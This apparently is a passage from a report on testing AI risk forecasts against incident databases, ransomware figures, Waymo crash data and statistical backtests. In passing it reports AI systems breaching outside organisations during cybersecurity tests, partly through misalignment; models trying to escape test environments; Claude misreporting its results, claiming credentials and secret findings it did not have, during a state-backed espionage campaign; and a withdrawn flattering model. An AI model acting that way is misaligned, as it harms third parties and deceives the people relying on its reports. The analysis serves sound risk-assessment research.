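OpenAI's decision resembles Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5. In both cases, the company had a weak sign of trouble and clear evidence that people preferred the new model, and it chose the new model. The weak sign came from expert testers at OpenAI and from alignment scores at Anthropic, so neither human impressions nor numerical tests were consistently the better guide.

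After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions. It is unclear whether those impressions predict serious problems. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts before every release, including those that go well, and checking how often a serious problem follows.

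## Incident databases and threat reports as a test record

Investigations can explain why a particular assessment failed, but to check an estimate of how often harm occurs, a modeller needs a record of many events, including minor ones. Public databases collect reports of AI incidents, and security companies publish figures on cyberattacks. Both help show what kinds of harm occur, but they are much harder to use for testing a predicted frequency.

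### What the main records contain

The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors accept or reject it under a set of rules. According to the database, these rules keep growing because AI has no settled definition. The first entries came largely from Google searches, in which a research assistant opened promising links from the top three pages of results. The database therefore describes its contents as "public incidents" rather than all the incidents known to people in the industry.

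AIAAIC is a similar project that also covers controversies and includes algorithms and automation more broadly. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses 2,034 AIAAIC incidents from May 2023 to June 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor, which searches the world's mainstream news every day. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as mostly automated. The monitor counts hazards as well as incidents, so an entry need not involve harm. In September 2026, one of its newest entries was a warning about AI from China's minister of state security.

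A fourth record, the MIT tracker, uses language models to classify the entries of the AI Incident Database, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Because the tracker relies on the database's entries, it can't independently confirm a trend found there.

| Record | What counts as an entry | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm from an AI system in use | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
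| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | At least 2,034 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard in the news | About 18,935 in November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | Entry in the AI Incident Database | Same incidents, reclassified |

The largest record is more than ten times the size of the smallest, mainly because they count different things. A forecast of "the number of AI incidents in 2027" would mean little unless it specified which record will be used to check it.

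### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries in a database depends on three quantities:

observed count = true rate × exposure × chance of being reported

Suppose an AI system causes one harmful event per million conversations, people have a billion conversations with it in a year, and 2% of the events reach a database. There are then 1,000 harmful events and 20 entries. The next year, the system causes the same amount of harm, but journalists take more interest and 6% of the events reach the database, so the number of entries triples to 60.

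The same rise could have other causes, as the last two columns show.

| | First year | More reporting | More use and reporting | Safer system, much more use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per million conversations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Share reported | 2% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
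| Entries | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A risk model that predicted a tripling of the rate would match the database perfectly but be wrong in all three later scenarios. A constant rate would be the correct prediction in two of them.

The rise in real counts illustrates the problem. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new incident numbers in the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026. The numbering implies 109 in the next three months, and Atherton (2026) reports 148 from May to July. The last figure is more than a third higher than the one before it, but Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from working through older news and that the editors' methods can produce pronounced clusters. The last batch included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo and several incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

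Other records have grown faster. The AIAAIC incidents that Tang and colleagues collected rose from about 19 a month before November 2024 to about 84 a month afterwards. The OECD monitor grew by about 1,300 entries in the eight weeks before 10 November 2026, roughly twice the monthly pace that Anti-Corruption Report had given earlier. Yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for how much people use AI.

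Reporting also takes time. The AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures, including those for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A forecast of 40 incidents for a year would be too high if the database showed 30 the following January, and too low if it showed 45 a year later. The modeller therefore has to choose the scoring date in advance.

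### Which harms reach the databases

Some kinds of harm are also much more likely to be reported than others. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, calls incident databases essential but selective, because they record events visible enough for someone to report, typically as named incidents. A fake video of a president is news within hours, but if a chatbot gives slightly wrong medical advice to 10,000 people, there may be no single event for a journalist to write about.

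This makes shares as hard to interpret as totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that systems for generating images, voices and video now account for about half of reported incidents, and that the proportion attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the proportion would also fall if reports of deepfakes grew faster than reports of other incidents. For example, if capability and robustness failures rise from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300, their share falls from 40% to 20% even though their number has grown by half.

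These biases affect any risk score built from the databases. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,200 incidents to develop a score that combines likelihood, impact and several adjustments. Testing such a score on the same incidents would be circular. Later incidents would provide a fairer test, but they come from the same news sources. A score that rated deepfakes as the greatest risk could do well on that test because deepfakes attract the most coverage.

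Comparing two databases can sometimes show roughly how many incidents both have missed. If one lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both, the first contains half of the second's incidents. This suggests that it contains about half of all incidents, for a total of about 200. But the calculation assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that had no chance of reaching either database.

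Better incident reporting would help more than better calculations. MITRE, an American non-profit, has opened a site where companies can report attacks on AI systems confidentially. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that investigators can check. It also proposes registering AI systems before any incident occurs. A register would provide a rough measure of exposure, although it would count a system with ten users the same as one with a hundred million.

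### AI's contribution and the cost of the damage

Even a complete record of events would not show how much of the harm AI caused. The OECD monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers break-ins at three organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in a single entry. An AI-generated explanation attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That resembles Anthropic's first account, but by September Anthropic had concluded that misalignment was also involved. The entry lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", so someone searching the monitor for AI systems that carry out attacks could easily miss it.

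Victims of ordinary cybercrime usually see the stolen files but not the attacker's tools. AI companies and security firms can see more. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks, several times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Such data could show what attackers try to do with AI, but an attempt to use AI is not evidence that the attack succeeded or that it would have failed without AI.

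Estimates of the damage also conflict. The average ransom payment that Murray and colleagues derived from a survey by the security company Sophos was about four times the figure from another firm, Coveware. Two sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while Sophos put it at 56%. Murray and colleagues suggest that Sophos's figures may be higher because it asked companies about their worst attack. A model that predicted that the average payment would double could therefore appear right or wrong depending on which source the tester used.

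The figures also change sharply from year to year. In the Sophos surveys, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to more than $2.7 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025. AI systems improved throughout, so a modeller might have concluded that AI raised recovery costs if they looked only at the first two years, or that it lowered them if they looked only at the last two.

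Any two quantities that rise over the same few years will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to look for a pattern that AI should produce and other causes should not. For instance, SaferAI's models predict that AI will increase the number of ransomware groups attacking small companies but hardly change the number attacking large ones. If reporting improves equally for small and large companies, it won't change the ratio between the two numbers.

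Interpreting that ratio would still require a long history of it. Murray and colleagues cite Coveware figures showing that the average victim's size fell by 32% in a single quarter, to 231 employees, at the end of 2023. SaferAI treats roughly that period as one in which criminals got no significant help from AI. A further shift towards small companies might therefore be a continuation of the earlier trend.

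### SaferAI's ransomware estimates

SaferAI compared part of its ransomware baseline with an outside figure. Murray and colleagues estimated that a group of about ten criminals makes 200 attempts a year without AI and succeeds in 6.4% of them, before any negotiation over the ransom. They put the average ransom at $165,000 per successful attack, counting victims who pay nothing. That gives each group about $2.1 million a year, or about $600 million in total for the roughly 3,000 people they assumed carry out such attacks. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

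The match is reasonably close, but the comparison tests only the product of several uncertain numbers. Halving the attempts and doubling the success rate would give the same total. Ransoms also make up only about a fifth of the model's $815,000 damage estimate for a successful attack. The rest is the victim's recovery cost, which does not appear on a blockchain.

The predicted effect of AI is harder to check. The table gives the most likely values for double extortion, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and threaten to publish stolen copies. The figures with AI come from SaferAI's simulated experts.

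| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Testing the predicted increase from 200 to 250 attempts first requires evidence that AI has reached the level in the last column. In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic tested it on. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues used was 12.5%, from an older system, and they warn that this probably understated what the leading systems could do. Given how quickly AI has solved the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks since then, the leading systems of late 2026 are probably near the top of Cybench, but solving those networks does not show that a system can find the hardest flaw in BountyBench. The prediction also assumes that criminals have unrestricted access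 to such a system, and they would need time to change how they work.

The other obstacle is that nobody publishes the number of attempts. Police and security companies mostly count victims. According to figures Murray and colleagues collected, the ransomware operation LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its software. That is about three victims per affiliate per year. SaferAI's baseline implies about 13 successful attacks a year for each of its larger groups. If that number rose to 16, each group might be making 250 attempts a year at the same success rate, or 200 at a success rate of 8%.

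Even exact records of attempts might not settle the question, because the scenario involves so few groups. Suppose the number of attempts each group makes per year has a standard deviation of 100 for reasons unrelated to AI. The average for ten groups would typically change by about 45 between two years by chance alone (100 × √(2/10)), which is almost as large as the predicted increase of 50.

The predicted number of groups depends heavily on a disputed definition. Murray and colleagues estimated a baseline of about ten groups by assuming that 40% of the relevant groups use double extortion. Other sources they consulted report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those cases may not involve encryption. Using 83% would raise the baseline to 19, more than the 18 the model predicts with the most capable AI. Criminals can also change methods. The group Cl0p, once known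 for double extortion, now increasingly just steals data, so the number of double-extortion attacks could fall while the harm from extortion grows.

For these reasons, no real test of the prediction is possible yet. The most useful evidence would be internal records from ransomware groups, which sometimes become public after a leak or a police raid. If such records listed failed attacks as well as successful ones, researchers could estimate the number of attempts and the success rate separately. They would still need records from several groups, covering the periods before and after the groups began using capable AI.

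### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did most of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. This fits poorly with SaferAI's scenario for espionage by the most capable states, in which the simulated experts expected the AI of late 2025 to reduce losses.

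Neither organisation compared the model's result with the campaign, but the comparison is worth making because Murray and colleagues report that all four factors in the model fell: the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. The campaign suggests that at least one well-resourced group expected AI to help, and that AI allowed a few people to attack many targets. This counts most directly against the predicted fall in attempts.

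But the campaign does not refute the estimate, which is an average over all such operations in a year. One group could benefit from AI while others wasted time on it. Anthropic also could not observe what the group would have achieved without AI, and did not estimate the financial damage. It discovered the campaign because the attackers used its service, so it would not have seen comparable operations that relied on human hackers.

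The campaign also differs from SaferAI's scenario, in which an elite state unit uses self-rewriting malware to steal designs from a large weapons contractor. According to Anthropic, the real group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, and its targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group may also have been less capable than the units in SaferAI's highest category.

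Some of Anthropic's findings even support the simulated experts' view that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They evidently still thought the AI was worth using despite the extra work.

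The best reason to distrust the espionage result is the model itself. Part of the predicted fall came from the simulated experts' narrow ranges, as Murray and colleagues recognised. The older BountyBench score may also have made the modelled AI weaker than the one the attackers had. Correcting both problems and rerunning the scenario would be more informative than arguing over one campaign.

### RiskLens and the twenty-month test

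The RiskLens tool suggests past AI incidents for the makers of a new product to consider. Tang and colleagues tested it on products that appeared after its training data ended, so their study looks like a rare test of incident data's predictive validity.

RiskLens was trained on 9,688 AI products and 346 incidents from May 2023 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o rated how relevant the incident was to the product in each of 50,000 pairs. RiskLens learned to predict those ratings from the similarity of the written descriptions and from eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users.

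Tang and colleagues then took a random sample of 150 products from the following twenty months. RiskLens and a simpler method that only compared the descriptions each selected an incident for every product. GPT-4o compared the two incidents without information about which method had selected each, and rated RiskLens's as more relevant for 128 products, or 85.3%.

As the market changed, autonomous agents rose from 1% of the earlier products to 18% of the later ones, so it is encouraging that RiskLens's advantage over the simpler method hardly shrank from the 86.2% measured on the earlier products. But nobody checked whether any of the 150 products went on to cause an incident, and RiskLens could win every comparison even if all of them turned out to be harmless.

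The judge was GPT-4o, which had also supplied the ratings used to train RiskLens. RiskLens had learned to imitate GPT-4o's relevance ratings, which probably gave it an advantage over a method that had not. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the earlier comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, and a second researcher verified those judgements. This suggests that GPT-4o's preferences were sensible, but both researchers had co-written the study and, like GPT-4o, they were judging relevance.

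The same data could support a real forecast. Using only the information available in October 2024, RiskLens could have predicted which products would appear in later AIAAIC entries and what kind of harm each would cause. Researchers could then have checked the predictions against the 1,688 incidents they collected from the next twenty months. A fair test would also need a simple baseline, such as a forecast that the most popular products will have the most incidents. That baseline might be hard to beat, because popular products have more users and attract more journalists.

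### Driverless cars

When exposure is known, an incident record can show how risk changes over time. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Calculating that decline requires data on passenger miles as well as a list of crashes.

Among AI systems, driverless cars come closest to this standard, because their operators record every mile. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023, the cars were in about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was about 80% lower for these crashes and 55% lower for all crashes reported to the police.

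American rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes to the government, while human drivers often settle minor collisions without telling anyone. Comparing Waymo with human drivers on all reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is. Injuries are a better basis for comparison because people report them more consistently, although not always. The types of road and the hours of driving also have to match.

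Waymo had published something close to a prediction a few years earlier. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, and simulated what Waymo's software would have done. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all 52 simulated crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe.

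The simulation and the later record both suggest that the cars are safer than human drivers, but the record does not confirm the simulated figures. The simulation covered fatal crashes, which happen roughly once per 100 million miles with human drivers, so the 7.1 million miles in the record were far too few to test it. The simulation also included only crashes that people had caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Waymo would have had to turn the simulation into an expected number of crashes per million miles, including the new kinds, before its cars drove those 7.1 million miles to make it a testable forecast.

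## What can be concluded from a handful of events

Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles were far too few to test a prediction about fatal crashes. The exposure needed for such a test depends mainly on how rare the event is, and basic mathematics is enough to calculate it. Testing predictions about the worst harms in AI risk models would usually take decades.

### How long a quiet period has to last

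The usual starting point for counting rare events is the Poisson model. It assumes that events occur at a constant average rate, and that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ per year, then:

probability of exactly k events in t years = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k. For zero events, the formula reduces to e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.1 a year, or one event per decade on average, the chance of no events is 90% over one year and 37% over a decade.

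By convention, statisticians reject a prediction if the observed result, or anything more extreme, would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the prediction were true. The probability of no events falls to 5% when λt, the predicted annual rate times the number of years, reaches 3.0, so rejecting a predicted rate takes about 3/λ years without an event. That is six years for a rate of 0.5 and 30 years for a rate of 0.1. Rejecting a predicted 2% annual chance of a billion-dollar loss would take 150 years without such a loss.

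Drug regulators use the same arithmetic under the name "rule of three". If none of the n patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its frequency is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. For example, a trial of 300 patients gives a limit of 1% even if the drug never causes the side effect.

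*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. Waymo had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), but it did so by carrying passengers, who were exposed to whatever risk there was.

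Drawing conclusions about milder events takes much less exposure. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reports significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The human rate implies only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so even a car no safer than a human driver would have a 30% chance of having none.

An estimate that is too low can fail much faster than one that is too high. If a risk model predicts 0.01 events a year and one occurs in the first year, the chance of that under the model was only about 1%, so the usual significance test rejects the estimate immediately. But the true rate remains very uncertain, because one event in one year is compatible with anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

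Both assumptions of the Poisson model are also doubtful for AI risk. The rate is unlikely to stay constant for 30 years, or even for one. A changing rate can make a prediction easier to test, as long as the model specifies the trend. A rate that starts at 0.1 events per year and doubles every year implies an expected 3.1 events within five years, so five years without an event would be enough to reject it.

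Counting related events separately makes a record look more informative than it is. Anthropic's four break-ins during cybersecurity tests involved seven runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 14.4 for the expected number of such runs under the same conditions, with the upper limit about five times the lower. Counting the four incidents instead gives 1.1 to 10.2, with the upper limit more than nine times the lower. All four happened in the same supplier's exercises, so even four may overstate the number of independent events.

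### Choosing between two estimates

A regulator can compare two rival estimates using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result under one estimate divided by its probability under the other. The probability of three years without an event is e^(−0.3), or 74%, at a rate of 0.1 events a year, and e^(−1.5), or 22%, at a rate of 0.5. The ratio therefore favours 0.1 by about 3.3 to 1, although three years without an event are too few to reject either rate by the 5% rule.

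The probability of exactly one event in a year is 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 9.0%, if the rate is 0.1 per year, and 0.99% if the rate is 0.01. Observing exactly one event therefore favours the higher rate by about 9 to 1.

That does not mean the higher rate is nine times as likely to be right, because the conclusion also depends on what was reasonable to believe beforehand:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

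| Belief before the event | Probability of the 0.1 rate before | Probability after one event in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates equally likely | 50% | 90% |
| 0.01 five times as likely | 17% | 65% |
| 0.01 twenty times as likely | 5% | 31% |
| 0.01 a hundred times as likely | 1% | 8% |

Two people can therefore see the same event, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. They should both change their odds in the same direction and by the same factor. No event would change the mind of someone who had given the higher rate a probability of zero, which is a good reason not to assign zero to anything that is merely hard to imagine.

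Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from weather forecasting that averages several models instead of choosing one, giving more weight to those with a better record. If models with rates of 0.1 and 0.5 events a year start with equal weight, the average is 0.3. After three years without an event, the weights are 77% and 23%, and the average falls to 0.19. Weather forecasters can adjust their weights every day, but the weights on models of AI catastrophes might barely change for years.

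A likelihood ratio also compares only the estimates chosen for it. The single event that favours 0.1 over 0.01 would favour a rate of 1 over 0.1 by about 4 to 1. All these calculations also assume that any event would have been noticed. If only half of all events are noticed, three years with no recorded events favour 0.1 over 0.5 by only 1.8 to 1. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating the calculation with up to ten times the observed cases, to allow for unreported ones. This adjustment has no effect when no cases have been observed, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero.

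### Why the banks' test does not carry over

Banks routinely check their loss models against actual losses. Every trading day, a bank uses its model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced the standard coverage test, which asks whether the share of exceptions is compatible with the stated probability. For x exceptions in n days and a stated probability p, the test statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

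LR = 2 × ln{ [(x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n−x)] ÷ [p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x)] }

The test rejects the model at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. With 250 days and p = 1%, six exceptions give an LR of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the model fails at seven. It also fails with no exceptions (LR = 5.0), because a model whose loss estimates are never exceeded is probably overstating the losses.

International bank regulators use a simpler count. The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* to show how three possible cut-offs would perform. A model with 98% coverage has exceptions on 2% of days, twice the intended 1%.

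| Reject the model at | Accurate model wrongly rejected | 98% model wrongly accepted | 97% model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the Basel Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. In the amber zone, the bank has to hold more capital with each further exception, and in the red zone the supervisor may forbid the model. AI regulators could copy this graduated response, since it doesn't require them to accept or reject a model on weak evidence.

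Tests of AI risk models could also copy two rules from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. First, a day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by failing to keep records. Second, the bank compares its model with both its actual results and the results it would have had without trading during the day, then uses the higher count of exceptions. Making both comparisons partly separates errors in the model from the effects of what people did after the forecast. AI forecasts raise the same difficulty when a developer adds a safeguard after the forecast is made.

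Kupiec's coverage test is practical for daily losses but not for yearly catastrophes, because 250 observations would take 250 years. Over ten years, a catastrophe with a 1% annual probability has a 90% chance of not happening, and one with a 5% annual probability has a 60% chance. The test can't reject an estimate of 1% after ten years with no catastrophe, or even after ten years with one, for which LR is 2.9. Rejecting that estimate from a record with no catastrophes would take 191 years.

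Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A bank whose losses exceed the prediction on three days passes the test whether it lost slightly more than predicted or a hundred times more. In AI risk, most of the expected harm may come from a few very large events, so a model could pass a frequency test while greatly understating the harm.

### Scores that reward saying "no"

A scoring rule can compare forecasters directly when there are forecasts for many separate cases. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, which OpenAI used in its study of replayed conversations, is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). Lower scores are better under both rules.

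In an invented example, 1,000 companies use AI agents, and ten of them have a serious incident within a year. One forecaster gives every company a 0% chance of a serious incident and is right 99% of the time. Another gives every company a 1% chance. A third gives 12% to each of 100 companies judged risky and 0.5% to each of the rest. Five of the ten incidents occur among the 100 companies judged risky.

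| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every company | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 1% for every company | 0.0099 | 0.0560 |
| 12% for 100 companies, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0102 | 0.0537 |

On the Brier score, always saying "no" does almost as well as knowing the true average, and better than the third forecast, which is the only one an inspector could use to decide where to look. The third forecast scores worst because 12% was too high for a group in which 5% had incidents. The logarithmic score ranks the third forecast first. It gives the first forecaster, who always said "no", an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happened.

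The logarithmic score is better suited to rare events, but a single unexpected event can determine the result. A forecaster who assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an event that then happens loses 13.8 points, which is more than they would lose in total on a thousand forecasts of 1% for events that don't happen. Whether this penalty is fair depends on how the score is used, but it probably is fair for a regulator who relies on claims of extreme safety.

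A good score from a few related events can also be luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. If they pick one winner of the presidential election and make every other forecast fit, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one. An honest forecaster who allows for both outcomes will rarely come top. Forecasts about AI incidents can similarly depend on one shared unknown, such as whether criminals get hold of a leading system without safeguards.

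### Getting more out of the same years

Pooling scenarios is the simplest way to shorten the wait. If nine attack scenarios each have a predicted rate of 0.1 incidents a year, their combined predicted rate is 0.9 a year. It then takes a little over three years without an incident to reject the predictions as a set, compared with 30 years for a single scenario.

Pooling works only if the scenarios are independent. If all nine depend on criminals adopting the same kind of AI agent, and they have not yet done so, seeing no events in nine scenarios is hardly more informative than seeing none in one. Modellers could try to estimate the connections, but Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five parameters to 45 for ten. Pooling also tests only the total, so it can't distinguish nine scenarios with a true rate of 0.1 each from one with a rate of 0.9 and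 eight that never happen.

Another approach is to count precursors, as nuclear regulators do with near-accidents. Suppose a model predicts ten escapes from test environments a year, of which 1% lead to serious harm, or again 0.1 serious events a year. One year's records could show whether ten escapes is roughly right, but they would provide almost no evidence about the 1%. Showing that the share is no higher than 1% takes about 300 escapes without serious harm, which would take the same 30 years at ten escapes a year.

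Precursors therefore help to estimate the risk of serious harm only if the share that lead to it is known from other evidence and stays stable, and in AI that share may change. If Anthropic's new classifier stops runs in which a model tries to escape, the number of attempts could stay the same while far fewer end in harm. A modeller who still assumed that 1% of attempts end in harm would then overestimate the risk.

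Testing intermediate steps can save the most effort. In the payment-network example, three steps with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give a success rate of 0.002. A red team that attacked the whole chain would need about 1,500 failures in a row to reject that rate as too high. If it started separately at each step, it would need about 15 failures in a row to reject the first step's probability and about 30 to reject each of the others.

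The saving from testing steps separately depends on the list of steps being complete and on each test starting from the position a successful attacker would really have reached. Touzet and colleagues think it would be ideal to test every step under nearly real conditions, but that such test environments are not yet feasible.

### Checking continuously without cheating

The people responsible for an AI system will not wait 30 years before checking the record. But each time they check, they have another chance of rejecting a good model by luck. For a simple test of an average at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false rejection to about 19%.

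*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a way to test a model through a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the risk model at odds that would be fair if the model were right. The sceptic's money at any moment is the e-value. If the model is right, the expected value of that money is never more than $1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore check after every event and reject the model as soon as the total reaches $20, with no more than a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model.

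The sceptic can use the likelihood ratio as the bet. Suppose the model predicts 0.1 events a year and the sceptic thinks the rate is 0.5. Each event multiplies the sceptic's money by five (0.5 ÷ 0.1), and each year multiplies it by e^(−0.4), or 0.67. If the sceptic starts with $1 and one event happens each year, the sceptic has $3.35 after the first year, $11.20 after the second and $37.60 after the third, so the model fails in the third year.

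The sceptic has to choose each bet before seeing the result, but the events need not be independent, provided the model's forecast is supposed to be right given everything known at the time. That makes the method more suitable for AI incidents than a test that treats each year as independent.

This method does not create information, though. A sceptic who thinks the rate is 0.01 instead of 0.1 gains only about 9% per quiet year and needs 33 years to reach $20. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies the same difficulty in banking. E-backtesting can test a bank's estimate of its average loss on the worst days, which a count of exceptions can't do, and it doesn't need a fixed sample size. Oestmann and Dickhaus still had to work out how much data it takes to detect an underestimate of a given size, because being able to stop at any time doesn't help if the evidence never accumulates.

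### How hindsight flatters a model

Back-tests don't require waiting for new incidents, but with so few serious events, it is easy to pick one afterwards that fits the model. Suppose a risk model has no predictive value, and each of 20 known incidents has an independent 5% chance of resembling one of its scenarios by coincidence. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and an article about that one incident would make it look as if the model had predicted it.

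The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this problem in back-tests with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set and at least 10% in another. "Will an AI system cause a billion dollars of damage before 2035?" would have the same flaw in a back-test run today, because only a yes could already be certain.

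Questions written from old news have a different bias, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. The same is true of a question about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a flaw in supporting software.

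Tuning a model to past incidents is hard to avoid, since modellers need data to base their estimates on. Murray and colleagues base their estimates of risk without AI on historical rates and case studies, so matching those same cases is little evidence that the estimates are accurate. If the last four years had zero, one, zero and three incidents, a modeller who sets the rate to one a year to fit them will match the total exactly, but this isn't a successful prediction because the rate was chosen using those incidents.

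Language models can have a subtler kind of hindsight because their training data may include the outcome. Telling them to ignore later events fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because they can't reliably date their own knowledge. Limiting a search tool to old pages doesn't solve the problem either. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently in the results, though it became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. They suspect the search engine used later information to rank the old pages.

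Even a slight memory of the outcome can greatly improve a language model's forecast score. Suppose an honest forecast gives 40% to something that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule under a simple model of leakage, where half the leaked signal produces three quarters of the improvement. It also shows that the effect is largest for events that surprised people and received wide coverage. Serious AI incidents fit that description well, so the events people would most like to use in a back-test are among the least trustworthy for testing a language model's forecasts.

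The usual check for leakage, where a language model has memorised answers from its training data, is whether it forecasts events before the end of that data better than events after it. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after that date, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions and so failed the check. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training data ended than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

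They prove that forecasts and outcomes can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge without an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the training cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the events. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cut-off in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Back-tests with language models can therefore be worth running, but a before-and-after comparison isn't enough to justify them.

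### A minimum protocol

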